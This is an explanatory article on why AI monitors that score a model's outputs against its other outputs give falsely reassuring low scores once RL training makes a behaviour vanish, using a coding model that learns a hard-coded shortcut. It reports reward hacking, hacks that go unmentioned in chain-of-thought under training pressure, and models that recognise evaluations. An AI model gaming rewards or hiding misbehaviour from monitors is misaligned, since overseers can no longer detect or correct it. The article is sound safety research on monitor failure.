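# What Happens to a Monitor When the Behaviour It Compares Against Disappears

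## Monitors that judge behaviour by comparison

In AI safety, a monitor is a procedure that scores what an AI system does, so that people or a training process can act on the score. Researchers build monitors to catch models that cheat on tasks, deceive users or take actions nobody asked for. Some monitors apply a fixed test to each output. Many others compare an output with other outputs from the same model, with examples of good and bad conduct, or with the work of an earlier version of the model. A monitor's reference behaviour is the behaviour it needs examples of to make this comparison. Training can make that behaviour so rare that no examples turn up. The monitor may then keep returning low, reassuring scores even though it has measured nothing.

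### A coding model with two options

Suppose a model receives a programming problem with one visible test, which requires `total([1, 2, 3])` to return 6. The model can write a general solution (G) that adds up any list, or a shortcut (S) that returns 6 for every input. Both pass the visible test. A monitor reads each attempt and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

For a given input, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model viewed as this distribution is called a policy, and each complete draw is called a rollout. A policy that gives S a probability of 30% will produce an average of 2.4 shortcuts in eight rollouts. In reinforcement learning, the training program gives each rollout a reward, here for passing the visible test, and adjusts the model to make well-rewarded rollouts more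 probable. S gets the same reward as G and is easier to get right, so training can push nearly all the probability onto S.

Zhou and Tao (2026) produced this outcome in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, for 120 steps on short Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem at each step. The reward depended on one visible test and included a small penalty for longer code. Each problem also had two hidden tests. Without a monitor, 126 of the last 128 rollouts passed the visible test and failed at least one hidden test. None of the 128 passed all the tests.

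Monitors for this setting often read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Zhou and Tao gave a second language model the problem, the visible test, the chain of thought and the code, and asked for a suspicion score. Shortcuts scored 0.96 on average, but rollouts that passed the hidden tests scored 0.95, so the high score for shortcuts is little evidence that the monitor can detect them.

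The usual measure of that difference is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. To compute it, pair every S with every G and count:

AUROC = (pairs where S scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of S × number of G)

Suppose three shortcuts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five general solutions score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Pairing each shortcut with each general solution gives fifteen pairs. The shortcut scores higher in fourteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5, and Zhou and Tao's language-model judge reached 0.505.

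If all eight rollouts are S, there are no pairs and the formula divides zero by zero. scikit-fingerprints' *skfp.metrics.auroc score*, the reference page for one Python implementation, lists three options for this case: stop with an error, return "not a number" (the default), or return any number the user has chosen in advance.

### Where the comparison comes from

A monitor's comparison distribution is the set of samples it scores an output against, together with their frequencies. The samples can come from other rollouts on the same prompt, labelled examples of the current policy's behaviour, or a reference saved earlier.

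Other rollouts on the same prompt are the easiest comparison to obtain, because reinforcement learning generates them anyway. One of Zhou and Tao's monitors cuts the chain of thought off early, has the policy answer from there, and records how often that answer matches the final one. A hard-coded 6 is available from the first line of reasoning, while a general solution usually takes longer to settle. The training program then subtracts the mean score of the group of eight, divides by the group's standard deviation, and penalises only rollouts that come out above zero. If seven rollouts score 0.2 and one scores 0.9, the last is about two and a half standard deviations above the mean and is penalised. If all eight score 0.9, the standard deviation is zero and the program sets the penalty to zero, just as it does when all eight score 0.2. That zero is a fallback default, a value the designer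 picked for cases where no comparison is possible.

Monitors that look for wrong answers through disagreement have the same weakness. Semantic entropy samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and treats a wide spread across groups as a sign of error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on two kinds of mistake that Llama-3.1-8B makes on science questions: mistakes that vary from sample to sample, and mistakes that have the same meaning in all fifteen samples. AUROC was 0.88 on the varying mistakes and 0.46 on the repeated ones. A monitor of this kind would give a policy that writes S every time the same low score as one that writes G every time. In the model families they examined, varying mistakes became much rarer as models got larger, while repeated ones held steady or rose slightly.

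Labelled examples from the current policy require more work, because somebody has to establish which rollouts are S and which are G, but they allow a direct check of whether the monitor still separates the two. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads a coding model's internal activations. They computed its AUROC problem by problem so that easy-to-cheat problems could not inflate the score. Only 239 of their 315 test problems had examples of both kinds. In the part of the data where the model could edit the tests, only 17 problems had both among attempts that passed the visible tests. A shortage of comparisons widens the error bars well before it makes the AUROC undefined. On those 17 problems, one version of the detector scored 0.906, with a 95% interval from 0.815 to 0.981.

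Jiang and colleagues had that many shortcuts only because they used prompts that encouraged them. Under a neutral prompt, 0.9% of 4,000 attempts were shortcuts. If that rate held evenly across problems, a group of eight rollouts would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one. Zhou and Tao's unmonitored run had the opposite shortage, of rollouts that passed the hidden tests. They tested their monitors on 128 shortcuts and 128 rollouts that passed, all from the later part of the run, but none of the final 128 rollouts passed.

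Both these sources depend on what the policy still produces, so they run out under mode collapse, when a policy concentrates on one or a few kinds of output. If the missing behaviour has probability zero, the condition statisticians call positivity fails.

A stored reference remains available however the policy changes. It may be a frozen copy of the model from before training, a file of old rollouts, or a threshold computed from them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting the grader, as S does), sets each monitor's alarm threshold to flag 2% of passing episodes from models that had not yet gone through reward-hacking training. It used 187 passing episodes on one benchmark and 596 on another, so the threshold for the first depends on only about four episodes (2% of 187).

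A stored reference can stop applying. Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in old shortcuts and honest solutions, then used its score as a penalty during reinforcement learning. Its AUROC on the policy's passing rollouts fell from 0.96 at first to 0.14 by step 240, meaning that the classifier now usually ranked honest code as more suspicious than shortcuts. By then the policy had dropped most of the comments from its shortcuts, 339 of 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5, and cheating had climbed back to 46% of passing rollouts. The classifier still had its examples, but they no longer resembled the policy's code.

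A frozen model can also lose relevance more gradually. Zhou and Tao kept their unmonitored model together with a probe, a small classifier on the model's internal activations, and used this frozen pair to score the final rollouts of all ten runs. The unmonitored run scored 0.750 on average. A run with 95% shortcuts scored 0.324, so anyone who took 0.750 as the mark of a cheating policy would have mistaken it for a great improvement. The three runs with few shortcuts (9% to 16%) scored between 0.102 and 0.245, narrowly below the other seven. When each run was scored with its own model instead, even this ordering failed, with a run with 88% shortcuts scoring 0.247 and one with 16% scoring 0.540. Zhou and Tao conclude that neither method identifies which runs are under control. That caution is right with only ten runs, though the frozen pair did better.

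Held-out tests, by contrast, are an absolute check. They run `total([4, 5])` and check that the result is 9, and the verdict on one rollout is the same whether the other seven are G, S or missing. They are also an out-of-band check, because they do not use the monitor's own score. They can still be wrong. Jiang and colleagues found 150 attempts that took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests, nearly all of them working routines with extra branches for the visible inputs. Such errors do not increase just because the policy has become uniform.

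### Three meanings of "no alarm"

On a dashboard, a quiet monitor can be in any of three states.

A low score may mean that there is little of the behaviour to worry about, but only if the monitor can still give S a high score. In a run on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, Jiang and colleagues reported both a low rate of shortcuts (4% of passing solutions) and a detector that could still identify them (AUROC of 0.993 on the same policy's rollouts).

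It may have had nothing to compare, as with eight identical scores and a penalty of zero.

The monitor may also not be running, or it may run but produce output unconnected to the behaviour. Zhou and Tao's probe passed its trial before training with an AUROC of 0.775, read at the last token of the code. During training, the software instead read it after an added exchange in which the model answers "Yes" to a question about its truthfulness. The score there stayed around 0.000000001 from the first recorded step to the last in all three runs. Between 95% and 97% of the final rollouts were shortcuts, but a person watching only the score would have seen no sign of them.

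Operators of ordinary computer systems have long dealt with this ambiguity. Grafana's *No Data and Error states*, part of the manual for a dashboard and alerting tool, separates a Normal state from "No Data" (the query worked and returned nothing) and "Error" (the query failed or timed out). By default, each of the two abnormal states raises its own alert. But an operator can configure either one to appear as Normal, an option Grafana offers partly because such alerts can be a nuisance. A rule also goes to Normal if someone pauses or deletes it, as does an alarm that is already sounding if its data series disappears. The state alone doesn't distinguish these cases from an ordinary Normal, but Grafana attaches a note with the reason, such as "Paused" or "MissingSeries". If an operator has set missing data or a failed query to appear as Normal, notifications also carry −1 in place of the measured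 value.

Training logs may not preserve the monitor's original suspicion scores. Zhou and Tao's logs recorded the penalty after the group's mean and spread had been removed from it, so nobody can calculate the original scores from those entries.

### When the missing behaviour is the bad one

The worrying case so far has been the loss of G, but a monitor can also depend on examples of S, and losing those may be good news. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Many of them need some cheating to detect. OpenAI lists as a limitation that better-aligned models may misbehave less often in tests, which leaves such evaluations with less signal. A monitor that scores rollouts against each other gives the same uniform scores whether a policy has stopped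 taking shortcuts or always takes them.

Jiang and colleagues documented a real improvement when they used their detector as a strong penalty. Shortcuts fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the share of all attempts that were honest and also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% to roughly 16–19%. A separate language model labelled the passing solutions, so the evidence of improvement did not depend on the detector.

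A monitor that counts suspicious phrases can show improvement while reward hacking gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training pressure reached the chain of thought. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

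Bad behaviour can also disappear from every rollout the monitor scores but continue in ordinary use, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports on its alignment research site that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. When evaluations no longer elicit misbehaviour, OpenAI points to "neutral" evaluations, which test whether a monitor can follow a model's reasoning on tasks where nothing goes wrong. OpenAI calls it an open question how well these predict real-world failures.

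## How training removes the behaviour a monitor compares against

Training makes well-rewarded outputs more probable, and because probabilities add up to 100%, other outputs become rarer. The size of the drop depends mainly on the difference in reward and on the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. For an idealised version of training, an exact formula gives the end result.

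### The mixture that training aims for

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(new ‖ old) = sum over all outputs y of new(y) × log[new(y) ÷ old(y)]

Here "old" is the model before reinforcement learning, "new" is the policy in training, and the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. KL-regularised reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

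average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

where β is a number the developer chooses. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof of what the best policy is. Start by defining a "tilted" version of the starting model:

tilted(y) = old(y) × exp(reward(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives reward(y) = β × log[tilted(y) ÷ old(y)] + β × log Z. Put this in place of the reward in the objective, and the old(y) terms cancel:

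objective = β × log Z − β × KL(new ‖ tilted)

Z depends only on the starting model and the rewards, so training cannot change it. The objective is therefore highest when the last term is zero, which happens only when the new policy equals the tilted one. Under this policy, each output's probability is its old probability times exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Dividing the formula for G (the general solution) by the formula for S (the shortcut) removes Z:

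new(G) ÷ new(S) = [old(G) ÷ old(S)] × exp[(reward of G − reward of S) ÷ β]

Suppose G and S are equally likely at the start and β is 0.1. If S's reward is 0.3 higher than G's, S becomes exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as G, and G falls from 50% to about 4.7%. A group of eight rollouts then has no G about 68% of the time. If S's reward is 1 higher, the ratio is exp(10), and G appears about once in 22,000 rollouts, or once in roughly 2,750 groups of eight.

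A much smaller difference in reward can have the same effect when β is low. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that low values are common and give 0.001 as a value that leaves effectively one solution. At that value, a reward only 0.01 higher for S than for G produces the same ratio of 22,000 to 1. A small penalty for longer code, like the one Zhou and Tao used, could create that gap, because `return 6` is shorter than a loop.

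If two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays where it started. A model that begins with nine shortcuts for every general solution will still produce them in that ratio at the optimum, and 43% of its groups of eight will contain no general solution. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering β does not help the rarer output catch up. They propose raising the reward of good outputs that the starting model rarely produced. In the nine-to-one case with β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.22 for the general solution would make the two equally likely. But the bonus depends only on reward and rarity, so a rare shortcut that passed the visible test would get one too.

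*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. If the starting model gives every output some probability, every output keeps some, because the optimum multiplies each probability by a positive number. The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ on what counts as collapse. An output that appears once in 22,000 rollouts still has positive probability, but a monitor that compares eight rollouts will almost never see it.

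Some training runs have no KL penalty. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero and describe this as standard practice. The objective is then highest when the model puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs, even if they score only slightly higher than the others. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove.

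With β at zero and an exact tie between G and S, every mixture of the two is equally good, and the result depends on how the training program makes its updates. Take a toy policy that stores one adjustable number per output (a logit) and turns these numbers into probabilities. A plain gradient step changes each logit in proportion to

probability of the output × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose 60% of outputs are S and 20% are G, which both earn a reward of 1, and the other 20% are broken programs that earn nothing. The average reward is 0.8, and the logit of S rises by 0.12 units while that of G rises by 0.04. S gains more only because it was more common to begin with. This toy case shows how training can favour one of two equally rewarded outputs, but not how far the shift will go, because the effect fades as the broken programs disappear and a real network's outputs share parameters.

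### Groups with no contrast

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for tasks that a program can check, works with small samples. It draws a group of rollouts for each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If two of eight rollouts pass and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight receive the same reward, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

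Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact relation for rewards of 0 or 1. When k of g rollouts pass, the reward-driven update for that prompt is

[√(k × (g − k)) ÷ g] × (average direction of the passes − average direction of the failures)

A rollout's "direction" is the change to the model's parameters that would make that rollout more likely. The factor in square brackets is the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when four rollouts pass, 0.33 when only one passes or only one fails, and zero when all pass or all fail.

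If each rollout passes independently with probability p, the chance of a unanimous group is

p^g + (1 − p)^g

The chance that a group of eight is unanimous is under 1% at a pass rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate that most groups of eight are unanimous below a pass rate of 8.3%, and most groups of sixteen below 4.2%. Doubling the group size roughly halves the threshold, so larger groups help little once a behaviour is very rare. If G occurs once in 22,000 rollouts, a group would need about 15,000 rollouts for an even chance of containing one.

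The formula also applies to a monitor if p is the share of shortcuts instead of the pass rate, but a group of solutions can vary in method without varying in reward, or the reverse. If four shortcuts and four general solutions all pass the visible test, their rewards are identical and GRPO learns nothing from them, although a monitor can still compare the two methods. If the group is instead seven working shortcuts and one that fails because of a typo, GRPO can learn from the difference in reward, but the monitor has no general solution to compare the shortcuts against.

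When all eight attempts in a group are working shortcuts, the reward advantages are zero because there is no other behaviour to compare them with. A group-relative monitor penalty like Zhou and Tao's is zero for the same reason, so neither signal pushes the policy away from shortcuts.

### How often groups are unanimous

Published rates for groups of eight range from about 2% to 85%, but some authors count unanimous groups and others calculate the rate from an average.

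The 85% comes from Aphale and Liu, who calculated it for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open-weight coding model. They first trained the model on worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems, making almost six passes through the set, and then ran GRPO with a reward for passing all the unit tests. Before GRPO, 18.7% of single attempts passed. In one run, the pass rate fell to 8.5% by step 50 and 2.0% by step 200. Putting 0.02 into the formula gives 85%, and in nearly all of those groups every rollout fails. Aphale and Liu measured the pass rate on 40 evaluation problems, not on the training groups. They call the policy "effectively frozen" at that point, but its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts recovered from 0.18 to 0.33 by step 400, so some useful signal probably remained. For a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the same calculation gave about 3% or less.

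Applying the formula to an average pass rate can badly understate the share of unanimous groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight maths answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that 65–67% were unanimous, depending on how strictly a program checked the answers. The formula predicts only 9–10% from the average pass rate of about 25%. Xin notes that differences in prompt difficulty alone could produce such a gap. For example, if a model never solves half its prompts and solves each of the others 50% of the time, its average pass rate is 25% and the formula gives 10%, but just over half the groups are unanimous. The formula is convex, so if rollouts on each prompt are independent, uneven difficulty can only push the true rate above the formula's estimate. The 3% for DeepSeek-Coder is therefore best read as a minimum.

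The formula is much more accurate when applied to each problem separately. Bay and Yearick used recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems to predict that 44% of groups of eight answers would be unanimous. Drawing groups directly from the recorded answers gave a figure within two percentage points of that prediction.

Unanimous groups are also common in training runs. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems of intermediate difficulty. Between 28% and 45% of groups were unanimous, and the rate was highest in the smallest model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run in which 69% of 800 groups were unanimous, with all-fail groups outnumbering all-pass groups by almost four to one.

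The rate can rise or fall during training. In that last run, it often exceeded 75% before the model improved, because a weak model fails most problems on every attempt. It can also rise later as the policy becomes more consistent. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models trained to operate phone apps, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero grew from 14% at the start to 48% in a later stage.

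He and colleagues report that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while this happens. Across 245 training set-ups, a higher rate of unanimous groups in the first 100 steps was associated with lower final accuracy (a correlation of −0.785). The set-ups also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy directly and may account for some of the correlation. The rate is still worth recording because the program already has the rewards needed to compute it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, recommends logging it from the first step.

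### What still moves the policy

A zero advantage does not always mean a zero update. Hu and colleagues work through the case of a GRPO objective with a KL penalty. In a unanimous group the reward term vanishes, leaving

−β × KL(new ‖ old)

This expression has a maximum of zero, which the policy reaches by returning to the starting model. If that model wrote G half the time, an update on eight samples that all take the same shortcut makes G slightly more likely. Once G reappears in the samples, any reward gap in favour of S makes G less likely again. The optimum derived above is the point where these two effects balance.

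At β = 0 that pull is absent, but the policy can still change on a prompt whose advantages are all zero, because updates from other prompts alter the same network. Aphale and Liu also suggest that leftover momentum in the optimiser and weight decay (a routine shrinking of the parameters) weaken a policy's abilities when it gets little reward signal.

Adding a KL penalty may not solve the problem. When Aphale and Liu set β to 0.01 for their overtrained coding model, its best chance of solving a problem in ten attempts during GRPO fell from 0.53 to 0.46. They tried only one value of β with one random seed, so a different strength might have worked. A model that has lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning is also a poor reference for the penalty, which can only pull the policy back toward that model.

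### Three kinds of loss

Developers often track the variety of a policy's outputs with entropy, which is high when the policy spreads probability over many outputs and zero when it always produces the same one. A policy can lose the contrast a monitor needs with little or no change in entropy.

| What disappears | Eight rollouts from the coding model | Entropy on one problem | Dependence on the problem |
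|---|---|---|---|
| All variety | The same shortcut, word for word | Near zero | Can stay high |
| One behaviour | Eight differently worded shortcuts | Falls a little | Can stay high |
| Dependence on the input | Varied stock reasoning that would fit any problem | Can stay high | Near zero |

A complete loss of variety is the easiest to notice. Aphale and Liu measured the entropy of the first token (a word or piece of a word) of a response on five problems and took the lowest value. During GRPO, this value fell from 0.018 to 0.004 for the coding model with the most training on worked solutions, and from 0.078 to 0.049 for the model with the least. One token on five problems is a crude measure, but it separated the two models early in training.

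Entropy is much less useful when a single behaviour disappears. Suppose a model has 500 wordings of G and 500 of the shortcut S, all equally likely. If every G disappears and the wordings of S stay equally likely, entropy falls from log(1,000), or 6.9, to log(500), or 6.2. Losing one of two equally common behaviours lowers entropy by at most log(2), about 0.7, provided the wording of what remains is as varied as before. Someone watching total entropy would find it hard to tell that drop from an ordinary change in style.

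The KL optimum leads to this kind of loss when all shortcuts earn the same reward and that reward is higher than G's. The shortcuts displace G, but their probabilities relative to each other do not change. The model may keep varying its comments and variable names while never writing a general solution. To notice this loss, or the repeated mistakes that Tan and colleagues studied, a developer has to sort outputs by what they do, for instance by running held-out tests.

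### Template collapse

A model can also write varied reasoning that has little to do with the problem in front of it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They studied agents, models that act over several turns and see the result of each action before choosing the next. Their analysis starts from a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is the model's full input, and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) measures how much the reasoning varies across all inputs, and H(Z|X) measures how much it varies when the input is fixed. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much information the reasoning contains about the input.

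Entropy monitors usually track H(Z|X). A model might have four equally likely pieces of reasoning for each of two coding problems. If the two sets do not overlap, H(Z|X) is log(4), or 1.39, and the mutual information is log(2), or 0.69. If the model uses the same four for both problems, the mutual information is zero but H(Z|X) is still 1.39, so the entropy monitor's reading does not change.

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a batch of training rollouts. For each piece of reasoning, they compute the probability the model assigns it under every prompt in the batch. One measure is how often the true prompt, the one that produced the reasoning, gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts and complete template collapse, that would happen 1.6% of the time, the rate of random guessing. A second measure compares the log-probability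 per token under the true prompt with the value under an equal mixture of all the prompts. The difference approaches zero as the reasoning becomes generic.

The experiments mostly used Qwen2.5-3B, with four reinforcement learning algorithms and up to 400 rounds of 128 rollouts. The seven tasks included box-pushing puzzles, maths, web shopping and writing code. Without countermeasures, the mutual information estimate fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Checking that outputs had the required format could not replace the mutual information estimate, because some runs had almost perfect formatting but low mutual information.

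Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures. That is clearly better but still only moderate, and the paper contains a counterexample. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, ordinary training reached 12.9% success with a mutual information score of 0.83, while a variant that kept only the best and worst rollouts for each prompt reached 16.8% with a score of 0.20. The measure is more useful as a warning that reasoning has become generic than as a proxy for performance.

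Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to the shortage of reward contrast described above. They sorted prompts into six buckets by how much the rewards varied within each prompt's group. The reward-driven part of the update grew steadily from the lowest bucket to the highest, while the part from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus (an extra reward for varied output) stayed about the same size. These regularising terms therefore dominate the update when there is little reward contrast. Wang and colleagues argue that the terms push in the same way whatever the prompt is and gradually erase the differences between prompts.

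To test this, they trained four separate Sokoban models, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variation.

| Prompts used for training | Success | Mutual information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variation | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variation | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Mutual information falls at every step, while entropy is nearly as high in the bottom quarter as in the top. This is good evidence that training on low-contrast prompts makes the model's outputs depend less on its inputs. The evidence that reward variation itself is the cause is weaker, because prompts with no variation also tend to be ones the model always solves or always fails.

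The role of the KL penalty is also doubtful. According to Hu and colleagues' derivation, the penalty alone returns the policy to what the starting model would have written for the same prompt, and that output normally varies with the prompt. An entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy back to the starting model, so it seems the more likely cause. The bucket measurements combine the two terms, so they can't show which one is responsible.

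Mutual information would also miss the loss of G, because a shortcut depends heavily on its problem. The model has to return 6 for one visible test and 9 for another, and its reasoning may discuss those values in detail. A policy that writes only shortcuts, in varied words suited to each problem, would score high on both entropy and mutual information. Wang and colleagues call that combination "diverse reasoning" and treat it as the desired state.

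## What monitors report after the variation is gone

A monitor that compares rollouts still has to return a number when the rollouts no longer differ. A suspicion score standardised within a group is then zero, and so is the entropy of a set of sampled answers.

### Scores standardised within a group

Written as formulas, the group-relative penalty that Zhou and Tao used is:

z = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

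training reward = task reward − α × max(z, 0)

They set α to 1, and they set z to 0 whenever the standard deviation is 0.

If eight rollouts all take shortcuts and all score 0.90, none is penalized. If one of them scores 0.91 instead, the mean becomes 0.90125, the standard deviation becomes about 0.0033, and that rollout has a z of about 2.6. A rollout that scores 0.9 among seven that score 0.2 gets exactly the same z.

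Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a paper about training language models to recommend films, books and music. Adding the same amount to every score in a group, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, leaves the standardised scores unchanged. If seven of eight scores are equal and the eighth is higher by any amount, its z-score is √7, or about 2.65. (It is 2.47 for Li and colleagues, who compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight.) The squares of the eight z-scores also add up to a fixed total. A standardised penalty therefore keeps its full size as rollouts become more alike, and drops to zero only when the last difference disappears.

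Adding a small constant to the standard deviation reduces that drop. Li and colleagues add 0.0001. With their formula, the rollout at 0.91 still gets a z-score of 2.41, but a rollout at 0.9001 gets only 0.65 when the other seven are at 0.9.

Noise has a lot of influence when tiny differences in score lead to full-size penalties. If eight shortcuts all deserve 0.90 but the monitor's scores vary by 0.01, standardising turns that noise into large penalties that fall on rollouts at random. Wang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error that the same problem causes with GRPO's rewards. For a given amount of noise, the minimum squared error of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a quarter of the variance means four times the minimum error.

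How much this matters in practice is less clear. When Li and colleagues standardised finely graded rewards within each group, Llama-3.2-3B's KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally with the same kind of reward once they also controlled the length of its output. They describe the amplification as a worst case rather than the typical outcome.

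The penalty on each shortcut also shrinks as shortcuts take over. Imagine a perfect monitor that gives every shortcut one score and every general solution a lower one. If k of g rollouts are shortcuts, each shortcut's z is

√[(g − k) ÷ k]

The penalty on each shortcut shrinks as shortcuts become more common. In a group of eight, the penalty is 2.65 for a lone shortcut, 1 each when there are four, 0.38 each when there are seven, and zero when all eight are shortcuts.

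An unstandardised penalty would still not affect training in a uniform group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and an equal penalty of 0.90 on every rollout cancels out. But the training log would contain 0.90, and a person reading it would have a reason to look at the code.

### The same median with 9% and 94% shortcuts

Zhou and Tao trained policies against three monitors, with three random seeds for each, and compared them with one unmonitored run. The first monitor is the activation probe. The second, Cut, stops the chain of thought a quarter of the way through, draws four answers from there, and records the share that match the final code. The third, SCL (self-commitment latency), does the same at five points between 10% and 90% of the reasoning and takes a weighted average.

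Each monitor first had to pass the offline trial on 256 rollouts, which required an AUROC of at least 0.65 and a 95% interval that stayed above 0.5. The probe reached 0.775, SCL 0.751 and Cut 0.732. These scores are moderate, with wide intervals (0.628 to 0.850 for Cut). The ranking means little because Zhou and Tao fitted the probe on rollouts from this set and used the other two monitors without fitting.

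They then trained for 120 steps and ran the hidden tests on 128 final rollouts from each run. A shortcut here is any program that passes the visible test but fails a hidden one.

| Run | Shortcuts | Passed all tests | Failed the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCL, seed 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| SCL, seed 1 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| SCL, seed 2 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Cut, seed 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
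| Cut, seed 1 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| Cut, seed 2 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 56.2% |

The median monitor score before standardising was exactly zero in all six runs, so at least half the rollouts in each run showed no early commitment to the final code. In the unmonitored run, where 98% of rollouts were shortcuts, the median SCL score was 1. Some runs therefore lowered the score while keeping the shortcut.

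Averages were no more useful. The mean suspicion score for SCL stayed between 0.014 and 0.019 whether the run had 16% shortcuts or 94%. For Cut, the run with 93% shortcuts had the lowest mean, 0.020, while the two runs with few shortcuts had means of 0.127 and 0.154.

High scores were more informative than low ones. The unmonitored run and the three probe runs all had a median SCL score of 1, and at least 95% of their rollouts were shortcuts. No run with a high score had few shortcuts. These results are a reason to distrust low scores from these monitors, but not a reason to avoid acting on high ones.

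Three runs per monitor can show that one reading is compatible with very different behaviour, which is all Zhou and Tao claim. They can't show how often each outcome occurs or whether Cut works better than SCL. Even if an outcome occurred in all three runs with one monitor and in none with the other, the p-value would be 0.1.

The three better runs also don't count as controlled. The other three had switched to shortcuts by steps 40, 54 and 96, counting from the first of five consecutive steps in which fewer than 10% of rollouts passed the hidden tests. The better runs had not yet switched by step 120. They also failed the visible test about half the time. Zhou and Tao read 90 of those failures and classed 88 as real but mistaken attempts at a general solution.

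A low Cut or SCL score may partly reflect longer code rather than later commitment. Both count a match only if the code is identical apart from spacing, and a policy can reproduce `return 6` far more easily than a long program. In the second SCL run to tip, 86 of the 113 shortcuts were not plain hard-coded answers, and Zhou and Tao did not establish what they were.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the rule that sets z to 0 in a uniform group. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their set-up makes a near-zero score easy to reach, since the penalty depends only on differences from the group's mean and a uniform group is not penalised. But none of the Cut or SCL runs replaced that zero with another value, or the standardised penalty with an absolute one.

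Their logs suggest that the rule applied often. The mean penalty per run was between 0.17 and 0.26. If a group of eight has any spread, its mean penalty must be at least 0.25 (or 0.23 if the standard deviation is calculated with a divisor of seven). This minimum occurs when one score is above the mean, one is equally far below it, and six are exactly on it. If the logged means cover every rollout, at least a quarter of the groups in the lowest run had no spread. The effect a different rule would have had on those groups is unknown.

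### The probe that never moved

The scores in the probe runs didn't vary because the software read the probe in the wrong place, which left the score at about a billionth from the first recorded step onward. Training therefore can't have pushed the score down to that level. These runs leave open whether a working probe would have prevented shortcuts.

These were in effect three more unmonitored runs. They tipped as the run with no monitor did, at steps 28, 49 and 58 compared with its step 54. Zhou and Tao had connected this probe to training both as a direct term in the model's loss and as an amount subtracted from the reward, but subtracting a billionth from every reward changes nothing.

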